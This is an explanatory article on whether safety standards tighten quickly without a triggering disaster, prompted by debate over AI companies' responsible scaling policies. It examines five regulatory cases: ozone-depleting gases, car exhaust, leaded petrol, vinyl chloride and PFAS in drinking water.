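# How fast safety standards have tightened in industries without a triggering disaster

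## Why is it disputed whether safety rules can tighten quickly without a disaster?

A safety standard is a requirement meant to limit the harm that a product, workplace or industrial activity can do. Governments impose regulatory standards by law, such as a limit on the amount of a chemical in drinking water. Companies adopt voluntary standards, alone or through a trade association. How quickly both kinds become stricter, and whether that takes a large accident, is a question in the history of regulation. Since 2023 it has also mattered to a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI).

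The dispute is about the safety policies that AI companies write for themselves. Companies presented these policies as first versions, and supporters expected later versions to be stronger. A critic then asked for an example of any industry whose rules had grown more ambitious within five years. He said the one example he could think of had needed decades of accidents.

### What the companies promised

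A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about them. The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The group used the term "responsible scaling policy", where scaling means building ever more capable models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) says a good policy must specify which abilities would make it unsafe to continue scaling, which protections the company needs in the meantime, how it will catch warning signs early, and whether it is prepared to pause if protections lag behind. The policy must also let outsiders check that the company keeps its word and does not change the policy in a rushed or opaque way.

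Such a policy works through if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model shows a stated capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted one in September 2023. In an example from Anthropic (2026), if a model knows enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company should bring in stricter safeguards. Some of these make it harder to misuse the model, and others make it harder to steal its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and moved from ASL-2 to ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first version.

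AI developers had reason to expect that early versions of these policies would need work, partly because they were writing rules for models that did not yet exist. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely blank because it could not say which safeguards would suit models several generations away.

Methods for measuring risk were also immature. Anthropic admitted in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that parts of the original policy were ambiguous, and that overly specific requirements would not last where the research questions were still open. Experts disagreed about which risks to prioritize, even for chemical and biological weapons, and no test could guarantee that it had revealed everything a model could do. In response, the company committed in the policy to publish a description of the capabilities for which ASL-3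 safeguards would no longer be enough before it began any work that required those safeguards.

Advocates also had a political reason to tolerate a weak first version, because they expected something firmer to follow. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a summary of the original proposal, says that companies can adopt voluntary policies quickly and that regulators can later borrow the tests and procedures that work. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a 2023 essay by an advocate of the idea, calls Anthropic's policy "preliminary" and says that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation.

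Safeguards can grow under such a policy in two ways. A company that follows an unchanged if-then rule will add protections as its models gain abilities, because the rule requires them. A company can also rewrite the rule so that the same model needs more protection than before. The expectation that ambition would rise is about rewriting the rule.

Not everyone had promised that revisions would only make the rules stricter. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that he always saw Anthropic's original policy as a "v1" to revise as the company learned, and he defends a revision that moved away from the implied promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind the policy in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers the same revision a broken promise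 that people had relied on. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, but the number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became stricter.

### Campos's challenge and Hubinger's reply

Siméon Campos published his criticism in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic's first policy came out. He had spent about ten months working on AI standards in European and international committees, alongside risk managers from fields such as medical devices and cars. He had also spent several months reading the safety standards of dangerous industries, especially nuclear power.

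Most of Campos's essay is about how companies judge risk, not about speed. Ordinary risk management begins by deciding how likely a given harm can be before it is unacceptable, and Campos found no such figure in the companies' policies. Anthropic had described one danger from ASL-3 models as "unlikely", and he asked whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. He also objected to an escape clause in METR's proposal that would let a careful company carry on if it judged its less careful rivals to be the greater danger.

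In a few lines late in the piece, Campos wrote that defenders of the policies tended to say they were a first version and would become more ambitious. He asked for evidence of that happening "over a 5 year timeframe, in any field or industry". The example he could think of was aviation, where it had taken decades and repeated crashes. He asked the defenders to say so if they were counting on large accidents to force the improvement, or on having plenty of time.

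The short remark mattered because it was an objection to the basis of the whole approach, although Campos treated it as one complaint among many. He and his opponents agreed that the first versions of the rules were too weak for dangerous models. If such models were only a few years off, the approach depended on how much stricter the rules could become before they arrived. And if rules in other industries had only ever tightened that fast after a catastrophe, then rules that started weak would, in practice, either tighten only after a catastrophe or tighten too late.

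Still, Campos was asking for evidence; he did not show that fast tightening without a disaster never happens. Since he said "any" industry, one well-documented counterexample would literally answer him, but it would do little to reassure anyone who wanted to know what to expect. His wording also leaves room for argument. In the body of the essay he writes of raising ambition over five years, while in the summary he says that nobody has shown "substantial improvements to a framework" within "a few years". A tenfold cut in a single exposure limit might meet one of these descriptions but not the other.

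Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, replied on 26 October 2023. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said that nobody was disputing this. The real question for him was what would happen if governments wrote such policies into law, and he thought that early rules would make better ones easier to pass later. He suggested that Campos could only think otherwise because Campos expected AI to become dangerous before anyone had a chance to revise the rules. Hubinger found that unlikely. He expected new policy windows, periods when legislators are ready to act, to open in rapid succession as AI's economic impact grew.

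This is an argument about how politics works, and it contains no example from another industry. Campos and Hubinger disagree about whether political attention returns after a first law passes. If a legislature passes one law and then leaves the technology alone for fifteen years, a weak law uses up the opportunity, and Campos is right to want a strong law or none. If the legislature returns to the subject every year or two, the next law can build on the weak law's definitions, an office with trained staff, and companies that are used to reporting. Hubinger was betting that legislatures would return often. He expected the technology's economic importance to create opportunities for new laws, so rules could tighten for a reason unrelated to accidents.

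By 2026 Karnofsky had lost confidence in this prediction. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the case for these policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, and that this was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He may be judging his prediction a little too harshly. As Anthropic points out, California, New York and the European Union have all moved to make developers publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. But these measures mostly just require developers to have a framework. Karnofsky sees no government close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions.

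### The search for case studies

The natural way to test Campos's suspicion is to look at other industries, and several people had begun to do so before he wrote. CSET's *Repurposing the Wheel* (2023) describes workshops that a Georgetown University think tank and a partner in Washington held in the fall of 2022 on how standards had developed elsewhere. In 2024 Anthropic said it was also looking for practices to borrow from nuclear security, biosecurity, aerospace and other fields, though it expected none to be a perfect match.

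The largest collection came from Karnofsky. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, published on 26 May 2023, Karnofsky (2023) invited anyone who could do the research to write up how a standard in another industry had worked. He offered at least $75 an hour, normally for up to 50 hours per study, and would recommend that the foundation Open Philanthropy fund the work. He preferred standards for high-stakes activities, such as nuclear power, airlines, drugs and laboratories that handle pathogens. He especially wanted voluntary standards that had later shaped the law, and standards that require auditors to use judgment and not just a checklist. He wanted studies of failures as well as successes, and gave the example of credit ratings that had misjudged the risk of bonds.

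Karnofsky started with a view of speed similar to Campos's. He had the impression that standards often take a very long time to develop and spread, and he hoped the case studies would show how to go faster. But none of his criteria for selecting cases concerned how quickly a standard had tightened or whether a disaster had come first.

*Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries* (Karnofsky, 20 June 2024) links to a public spreadsheet with about forty entries. They range from drug development, aviation, nuclear power and bank capital to fair trade labels, doping controls in boxing and NASA's precautions against hypothetical Moon life during Apollo 11. Karnofsky had paid for most of the studies directly. The list includes only those he had permission to share, and it reflects what interested him and who applied, so it is a useful set of leads but a poor statistical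 sample.

According to a note on the original call, he would likely post some reflections later. In June 2024 he explained that he had hoped to write them up but had taken so long that he was publishing only the links for now. He seems not to have published the write-up by December 2026. The closest thing is a remark in his 2026 essay that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. He presents this as an observation from policy discussions about AI, not as a finding of the forty studies.

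Answering Campos requires a base rate, which is how often something has happened among past cases treated as comparable (the reference class). Here, the base rate would be the share of standards in that class that became much stricter within about five years without a disaster. The result is quite sensitive to what one counts as "much stricter" and as a disaster.

### What counts as fast, and what counts as a disaster

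Fast tightening means that, within five years, a limit falls by at least half or a substantial new duty comes into force. For limits, the size of the change is the tightening factor, the old limit divided by the new one, and it means little unless the number of years stands next to it. An invented example:

The limit on dust in the air fell from 10 milligrams per cubic metre in 2001 to 2 milligrams in 2005, a fivefold tightening in four years.

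A new duty, unlike a cut in a numerical limit, can't be measured as a factor. If a law requires manufacturers for the first time to test a product before they sell it, the change may matter more than halving a limit, but somebody has to judge whether it is "substantial". A base rate that includes new duties will be higher than one that counts only changes to numerical limits, and easier to dispute.

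How fast a standard tightened also depends on which dates are compared. A limit can stand for thirty years and then drop by a factor of five in a single step, which is very fast measured from the day of the decision but slow measured from the year of the first limit. Campos was asking about young policies, and such a case offers little reassurance to someone who needs a second version soon. A legislature may also adopt a strict limit today that takes effect in eight years.

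Nor is a change in practice the same as a change in the rule. Campos quoted figures from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, on how often a reactor core might suffer damage in theory. The American regulator's requirement for reactor designs was once in 10,000 years. The utilities' own requirement was once in 100,000 years, and the best plants in operation achieved about once in a million. So the best plants did a hundred times better than the legal figure, and none of that would show up as a tightening factor for the regulation. (These gains do not answer Campos either, since they are a snapshot and the figures give no dates for the improvement.)

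A triggering disaster is a sudden accident with large harm that officials cited as a main reason for a stricter rule. The definition relies on stated reasons because readers can check them in the preamble of a law or the record of a hearing. However, officials sometimes have reasons they don't state. They may cite a famous accident to justify a rule they had already drafted, or leave out an embarrassing accident.

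Rules can become stricter for reasons other than accidents. For example, a legislature might cut by four-fifths the amount of toxic gas that a chemical works may store, and the cut could have any of five causes. A tank may have burst and killed three hundred people, which is a sudden disaster. A valve may have failed while the wind was blowing out to sea, so that nobody died but everyone could see what might have happened, which is a near miss. Doctors may have found, over fifteen years, that people who live downwind have more lung disease than others. This is slow harm, which builds up gradually and which people discover by measuring it. Engineers may have calculated that the ageing tanks will probably fail within ten years, although none has failed yet, which is forecast harm. Or there may be no new evidence of danger, only political or commercial pressure, as when a party wins an election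 on a promise of cleaner industry, or a rival firm that no longer needs the gas lobbies for a rule that would hurt its competitor.

| Cause of the stricter rule | Had serious harm already happened? | Was there a single event? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden disaster | Yes | Yes |
| Near miss | No, or very little | Yes |
| Slow harm | Yes | No |
| Forecast harm | No | No |
| Political or commercial pressure | Not as the reason for the rule | No |

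Read literally, Campos's contrast is between steady improvement and improvement driven by crashes. On that reading, every row except the first is a counterexample, including slow harm. So is any rule on air pollution or workplace chemicals that followed from medical statistics rather than an explosion. A critic can fairly reply that this is too generous. People downwind of the works were ill before anyone changed the law, possibly in greater numbers than a burst tank would have killed, and the legislature was still reacting to damage it could count.

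This reply matters particularly for AI. Anthropic describes its policy as a way to deal with risks that are not present when the company writes the rules but could emerge quickly. The closest category in the table is forecast harm. If the worry is a catastrophe with no smaller harms before it, then only rules that tightened because of a forecast, or under pressure without any event, are good evidence that AI rules could tighten in time. If AI produces near misses or measurable damage first, the wider set of cases is also relevant. People in the AI debate use the term "warning shot" for a limited incident that they expect to prompt action before a larger one, and a good deal of optimism about regulation depends on the hope that one will happen.

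Safety rules seldom tighten for a single reason. Officials may work on a rule for six years because of slow harm and then pass it in the month after an explosion. Almost every old industry has also had a serious accident, perhaps in another country, that its engineers and regulators remember. If any earlier accident disqualifies a case, hardly any tightening in aviation or nuclear power could count as disaster-free. More cases qualify under a narrower test, which excludes a case only if the rule's makers cited the accident as a main reason. Two careful researchers could therefore study the same forty industries, get every fact right, and still reach very different base rates.

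Political scientists study "focusing events", which are sudden, rare and harmful events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Officials have more problems than they can take up, so a sensible proposal may wait for years. After a crash or an explosion, the subject is urgent for some weeks or months, and anyone with a proposal ready has a chance to get it passed. A focusing event counts as a triggering disaster only if it involves large harm and officials cite it as a main reason for a stricter rule that follows. Many accidents get a great deal of attention without changing any rule. The attention also makes disasters easier to remember than gradual changes in rules. Most people can name an air disaster, but very few can name the year an exposure limit was halved, so anyone who searches from memory for examples of tightening will tend to think of crashes.

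## Which legal limits became several times stricter within five years without a disaster?

Pollution and workplace chemicals are good places to look for an answer to Campos, because their limits are usually numbers and officials have to publish reasons for changing them. Five cases since 1970 look like counterexamples: the treaty that ended most production of ozone-destroying gases, and American limits on car exhaust, lead in petrol, vinyl chloride in the air of plastics factories, and the "forever chemicals" called PFAS in drinking water. In each case, the headline cut was at least tenfold, and no crash or explosion prompted it. But some of the headlines overstate how much or how quickly the limits tightened. The figures for vinyl chloride and PFAS compare unlike quantities, and the carmakers' five-year deadline slipped by about five years.

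### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break up and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing.

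Governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September of that year. Industrial countries had to hold their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and cut it by half from mid-1998. The United States had wanted more, and the European Community and Japan much less. In London in June 1990 the parties agreed to stop entirely by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996. (Developing countries had about ten more years, and a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers stayed legal.)

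A phase-out has no overall tightening factor because its final limit is zero, but the amounts each version allowed in a given year can be compared. For 1997, the 1987 text allowed an industrial country to use 80% of its 1986 amount. The London schedule, adopted less than three years after that text, allowed 15%, a fivefold tightening, and the Copenhagen schedule allowed none. The London meeting took place three years before the original treaty's first cut was due. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a weak first version that quickly became strong.

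The speed came partly from a procedure in Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol. A treaty revision normally binds a country only after that country ratifies it, which can take years, but the parties to the Protocol can skip ratification when they tighten the schedule for a substance it already covers. Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. A government then proposes an "adjustment", such as an earlier end date, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before the parties meet. The parties try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Under the 1987 text, that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision takes effect six months after the official notice goes out and is "binding on all Parties", according to the clause reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E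 of The Montreal Protocol*. A government that voted against the decision can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

Adding a new substance is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting used both methods on the same day. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect on 7 March 1991, eight months after the meeting. The amendment, which added further chemicals, took effect in August 1992, after 25 months. When the European Community approved the London package in December 1991, "only the amendment" still needed approval, according to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991). The Copenhagen adjustments were also binding on all parties, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, and took ten months. The parties have since made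 further adjustments, including in 1995 and 1997, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, a list from the UN's environment programme (UNEP).

The ozone hole helped make governments willing to use the procedure. In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. The discovery added to the pressure on the negotiators in Montreal, but they did not treat it as proof because scientists had not yet shown that CFCs were responsible. In the weeks around the signing, research flights over Antarctica confirmed the link. In March 1988 a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The evidence from the hole therefore contributed more to the tightening of 1990 than to the original treaty.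 The Council of the European Communities gave "the most recent scientific evidence" as its reason for stronger controls.

The NASA panel also seems to have changed the position of DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. The panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Some people attribute the decision to self-interest, since DuPont had been working on substitutes that would sell at higher prices, and a worldwide ban would force its rivals to switch too. The dates suggest that the science determined the timing, though DuPont could afford to stop because CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Once the largest producer favoured a phase-out, other governments could hardly argue that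 one was impossible.

The ozone hole was a slow harm rather than a disaster, though a critic might disagree. It developed over years, scientists found it in a series of instrument readings that began in 1957, and nobody could name a person it had killed. Most of the damage people feared was still a forecast. But the hole was alarming and made good pictures, and it probably created some of the political pressure that an accident would have.

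The limits have held, despite some smuggling in the 1990s and new emissions of one CFC that scientists detected in 2018. They traced much of those emissions to eastern China, and the emissions then fell again.

### Car exhaust and technology-forcing

The Montreal negotiators knew of possible substitutes for CFCs, but when the US Congress set carmakers a steeper target in 1970, it had less idea how they would meet it. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which the Senate passed unanimously (Manheim 2020, *Transformation of Congressional Lawmaking by the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970*), required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 cars. A 90% cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. National exhaust limits had existed only since the 1968 models, so they too were tightened soon after they were introduced.

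The 90% target came from federal scientists, who had compared the air in the most polluted cities with the air they thought people could safely breathe, and calculated how far emissions would have to fall by 1980. Senators led by Edmund Muskie adopted the target but brought the deadline forward to 1975. The politics were unusually favourable because 1970 was the year of the first Earth Day, and President Nixon and Muskie, his likely opponent at the next election, were competing to be the stronger environmentalist.

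The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) describes the Act as probably the best-known example of technology-forcing regulation in the United States. In this kind of regulation, the legislature sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet and leaves firms to develop or license technology that can. John German, a former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official, told the motoring publication Hagerty that devices such as the catalytic converter were "black magic" to most people at the time.

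The law forced carmakers to finish and mass-produce an existing invention, which is easier than forcing them to make a discovery. By the late 1950s, the engineer Eugène Houdry had invented a rudimentary catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals that turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. According to Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, manufacturers did not take it up. The government accused them in an antitrust case of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, and the case was settled.

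Even so, the cuts came after the deadline. Four carmakers and a truck manufacturer applied for a one-year suspension, and EPA refused. A federal appeals court found the refusal poorly justified and sent the matter back to the agency. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (11 April 1973) granted the extra year but set interim limits for 1975. These were stricter in California, so that manufacturers would have to fit converters there first. Congress postponed the full cuts in 1974, after the oil embargo, and again in 1977. The 90% cut took effect for hydrocarbons with the 1980 models and for carbon monoxide with the 1981 models, except some with waivers. Congress settled for a weaker limit on nitrogen oxides, and the original limit became law for new cars only in the mid-1990s.

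Measured on the same test, the national limit for carbon monoxide fell from 34 grams per mile in 1970 to 15 in 1975, a factor of 2.3, and the limit for hydrocarbons fell from 4.1 to 1.5, a factor of 2.7. Most new American cars had a catalytic converter by then. The 1970 Act had called for a tenfold cut within five years, but that deadline was overambitious, and the full cut took ten or eleven years.

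Whether this case is free of disasters depends on how far back one looks. The EPA Alumni Association's *A Half Century of Progress* has a panel on two major episodes that established air pollution as a health threat. The best-known episodes of the period are the 1948 smog in Donora, Pennsylvania, which killed 20 people, and the 1952 London smog, which killed thousands. Coal smoke and industrial fumes, not cars, caused those deaths about twenty years before the 1970 vote. Cars produced the brown haze that Americans saw day after day in Los Angeles. Although people who voted in 1970 certainly knew that bad air could kill, it would be a stretch to call Donora the trigger.

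### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead compounds to petrol since the 1920s to stop engines knocking, but lead ruins catalytic converters. From 1974 EPA therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars fitted with converters. Separately, because lead is poisonous, the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in their petrol overall. By late 1982 the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon of leaded petrol.

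EPA expected the problem to disappear as old cars were scrapped, but it lasted. According to GAO, the auditing office of Congress, the agency's explanation was that drivers were keeping old cars longer, total demand for petrol was higher than expected, and some people put leaded petrol into cars that needed unleaded. In August 1984 the agency proposed a limit of 0.10 grams. The final rule, announced on 4 March 1985, lowered the limit to 0.50 grams from 1 July 1985 and to 0.10 from 1 January 1986 (EPA 1985). The last step, a fivefold cut, was therefore due ten months after the announcement.

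The limit became 11 times stricter in a little over three years, counting from the 1982 limit, or seventeen months, counting from the proposal. The old and new figures are directly comparable, and nearly all of the change took effect when the agency had said it would. This is probably the clearest of the five cases.

The EPA's stated reason for tightening the limit on lead in petrol was children's health. Lead damages the developing brain, and a national survey had found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the fall in the amount of lead refiners used. This made it hard to argue that petrol was a minor source. Wilson (1985) reported in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* that the agency's experts expected the new rule to spare 172,000 children from harm in 1986 alone.

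The agency's economists converted such figures into money in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985). They traced lead from petrol to blood, estimated how many children would be above a harmful level, and calculated the cost of medical care and remedial teaching. They also counted savings for motorists, because lead corrodes spark plugs and exhausts, and the benefit of fewer ruined converters. For 1986 they put refiners' extra costs at about $600 million and these benefits at about $1.9 billion. New evidence also linked lead to higher blood pressure in adults, and counting the heart attacks and strokes that might follow raised the benefits to nearly $8 billion. That part of the estimate was contested, but the other benefits alone were about three times the costs.

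A study that found large net benefits gave President Reagan's officials a reason to accept the gasoline lead rule by their own standards, which helps to explain how it got through an administration that had set out to deregulate. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Orders Gasoline Lead Cut* (1985) presented the decision as a reversal of the administration's earlier course.

The oil and additive companies still opposed the reductions and tried to undo them in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to EDF (2011), an environmental campaign group that had fought the companies. Farmers and the Department of Agriculture worried about old tractors, whose valves relied on lead for lubrication. EPA calculated that such engines needed between 0.04 and 0.07 grams per gallon, so the 0.10 limit left a margin. *Air Pollution*, a federal report on the phase-out, records that the agency also agreed to study farm engines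 before tightening the limit further.

To make compliance easier, EPA let refiners that went below the limit in 1985 "bank" the difference and use or sell it until the end of 1987. Some petrol in 1986 and 1987 therefore contained more than 0.10 grams, although total lead stayed within what the rule allowed. The arrangement relied on refiners' own reports, and GAO examined how well EPA was checking them. The limit was never reversed, and leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal in January 1996. Average blood lead among Americans fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

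A sudden accident with leaded petrol had occurred in 1924, when five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Several cities and states temporarily banned the product, but sales resumed after a federal committee investigated. EPA based its 1985 case on blood tests, not on those deaths.

### Vinyl chloride at work

Vinyl chloride is a gas used to make PVC plastic. In the early 1970s, the American limit on workplace exposure was a ceiling of 500 parts per million (ppm) of air, never to be exceeded. On 22 January 1974, the chemical company B. F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver. This cancer is so rare that three cases in one factory could hardly be chance.

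Ten and a half weeks later, on 5 April 1974, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency standard that cut the ceiling to 50 ppm. From the spring of 1975, OSHA required employers to keep the average over an eight-hour shift at or below 1 ppm.

The old ceiling of 500 ppm is more fairly compared with the new rule's short-term limit of 5 ppm, averaged over no more than 15 minutes. People often describe the change as a cut from 500 to 1, but the 1 ppm limit is an average over a working day. The drop from 500 to 5 is a hundredfold tightening in about fifteen months, which is still the largest and fastest of the five.

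OSHA first proposed that workers be exposed to no detectable vinyl chloride. A representative of Hooker Chemical replied that the company could not keep its plants running under that limit, and the trade association said that none of its members could operate under the standard that government health researchers had recommended. Both statements appear in the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a campaign's collection of industry warnings, so the selection is not neutral.

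The companies then sued and lost. The appeals court relied on studies in which rats developed cancer at 50 ppm and on the deaths of 13 workers, a number that had grown as other firms checked their records. It rejected the claim that the limit was technically impossible. *Society of the Plastics Indus. v. OSHA* (1975), in Environmental Law Reporter, summarizes the judgment. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*, a commentary in the same journal, observes that the judges were much more interested in the danger to the 6,500 workers than in how factories would comply, a question they treated "almost cursorily".

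They were right not to worry too much, because PVC production went on growing. Companies sealed leaks, improved ventilation and stopped sending people inside the reactors to scrape them clean by hand, much as OSHA had anticipated, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard*. But compliance was uneven. Investigators working for NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, found concentrations of up to about 85 ppm in one of three plants that made the gas, and some operators, loaders and laboratory technicians still breathed more than 1 ppm. The limit is still 1 ppm, according to J. J. Keller's *Vinyl chloride*, a current summary for employers.

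The rule followed thirteen deaths, but it arguably still counts as tightening without a disaster if a triggering disaster means a sudden accident. No tank had burst, and the men had breathed the gas for years. Their cancers developed slowly, and doctors recognized the pattern only by comparing medical records. The final limit also relied heavily on animal experiments, because nobody knew how much gas the dead men had inhaled.

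The order of events suggests that vinyl chloride should not count as a case without a disaster. In July 1973 the chemical manufacturers' association told federal researchers about preliminary European results that showed tumours in exposed animals, but the limit stayed at 500 ppm. On 22 January 1974 Goodrich reported the deaths of three men, and regulators cut the limit to 50 ppm before the end of spring. The announcement worked much like an accident, with a date, a place and victims whom newspapers could name.

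The second argument seems more accurate about what moved people, although the first is correct about the definition. The case is therefore a counterexample to the claim that rules tighten fast only after explosions, but not to the claim that they tighten fast only after people have died.

### PFAS in drinking water

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that make carpets, pans and packaging resist water and grease. They hardly break down, and they accumulate in the human body. The two most studied are PFOA and PFOS. The best human evidence on PFOA comes from a study, funded by a legal settlement, of about 69,000 people who lived near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. The study linked PFOA to kidney cancer, testicular cancer and four other conditions.

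In 2024 the United States limited PFOA and PFOS in drinking water to 4 parts per trillion (ppt) each. The 70 ppt from 2016 that is usually given as the earlier limit was only advisory. EPA's *Lifetime Health Advisories and Health Effects Support Documents* (2016) describes it as informal guidance that should not be taken for an enforceable federal standard. It replaced provisional advisories from 2009 of 400 ppt for PFOA and 200 for PFOS, according to AMWA, an association of large water utilities. Because the 70 applied to the two chemicals combined, the decrease depends on how much of each the water contains. The number fell by a factor of 17.5 for water with only one of them, and by a factor of just under 9, from 70 in total to 8, for water with equal amounts of both.

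The change also took almost eight years, so the numerical tightening for PFAS fails the five-year test. But the 2024 rule created a substantial new duty, because no federal law had previously required utilities to remove these chemicals. EPA formally decided to regulate PFOA and PFOS in March 2021, proposed limits in March 2023 and published the final rule in April 2024, just over three years after the decision. Utilities, however, had until April 2029 to comply.

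EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) set a health goal of zero for both PFOA and PFOS. After considering feasibility, the agency chose an enforceable limit of 4.0 ppt for each, which is about the lowest concentration that ordinary laboratories can reliably measure. It also set limits of 10 ppt for three other PFAS and a combined limit for mixtures of those three with a fourth. EPA expected the rule to prevent 9,614 deaths over the following decades. It estimated costs of $1,548.64 million a year and benefits of $1,549.40 million, counting only those it could express in money. EPA argued that the remaining benefits justified the rule, and it may be right. But a rule whose estimated costs and benefits are nearly equal is much easier to attack than one like the lead rule, whose estimated benefits are three times its costs.

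Utilities and industry groups challenged the rule in court in June 2024, and after the change of administration in 2025, EPA stopped defending part of it. In May 2025, EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities two more years to meet them, and drop the limits for the other four chemicals. This was roughly what the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, had requested. According to its *EPA Proposes to Extend Deadlines and Revise Definitions for PFAS Drinking Water* (2026), the office had asked for more time for small systems and the removal of the four chemicals from the rule.

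EPA has had trouble removing the four limits it said it would drop. The Safe Drinking Water Act does not let the agency replace a standard with one that protects people less, which may be why it argues that it never validly adopted these limits. In September 2025 it asked the appeals court in Washington to strike them down, arguing that it had not followed the law's procedure for public comment. The court refused in January 2026 to strike them down without a full hearing, and in March it refused to set that part of the case aside, according to the timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*. The judges heard oral argument on 18 September 2026.

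Meanwhile EPA has started to change the rule through ordinary rulemaking. On 18 May 2026 it published two proposals. One would withdraw the limits on the four chemicals. The other, in EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026), would move the deadline from 26 April 2029 to 26 April 2031 for any water system that asks. EPA says in *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) that many utilities need more time to test their water, build treatment plants and find the money. Neither proposal was final as of 21 November 2026, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026), so every limit from 2024 is still law, though no utility has yet had to meet any of them.

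### What the five cases share

The table gives the changes with like compared with like as far as possible.

| Limit | Change | Tightening factor and time | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs allowed in 1997, as a share of 1986 use | 80% to 15%, then to zero | 5.3 in under three years, then a phase-out two years later | Held |
| Carbon monoxide from new cars, grams per mile | 34 to 15, then to 3.4 | 2.3 in five years, 10 in eleven | Held after delays |
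| Lead in leaded petrol, grams per gallon | 1.10 to 0.10 | 11 in just over three years | Full ban for road vehicles in 1996 |
| Vinyl chloride, short-term limit, ppm | 500 to 5 | 100 in about fifteen months | Unchanged |
| PFOA and PFOS in drinking water, ppt | 70 combined (advisory) to 4 each (law) | About 9 to 17.5 in eight years | Delay proposed, not final |

In every case the harm was already under way and measurable. Scientists had decades of ozone readings from one Antarctic station. Doctors could test a child's blood for lead, and cities could sample their air for carbon monoxide. PFAS are detectable in nearly everyone's blood. For vinyl chloride the measurement was just a count of deaths, but the cause of death was so rare that three were enough to show the harm.

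Measurements showed that the existing limit was failing, which made the problem hard for regulators to ignore. The measurements also linked the damage to a particular source, so the lead industry could no longer blame old paint for all of it. Officials could then estimate roughly how large a cut they needed. The 90% cut in the Clean Air Act was calculated from city air, whereas a legislature without measurements would have had to pick a number and defend it. After the rule took effect, people could check that it had worked, which may be partly why nobody brought leaded petrol back.

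There was usually also a known or likely way to comply. Houdry's catalytic converter existed, refiners knew how to raise octane without lead, and chemical companies had candidates to replace CFCs. Vinyl chloride is a partial exception, because OSHA acted before anyone had shown that a whole factory could meet 1 ppm. Filters can remove PFAS, but the water utilities that must pay for them did not cause the pollution. They can only raise their prices, whereas DuPont could profit from a CFC ban by selling replacements. The PFAS rule therefore has the weakest business case of the group, which may help explain why it is the one now being weakened.

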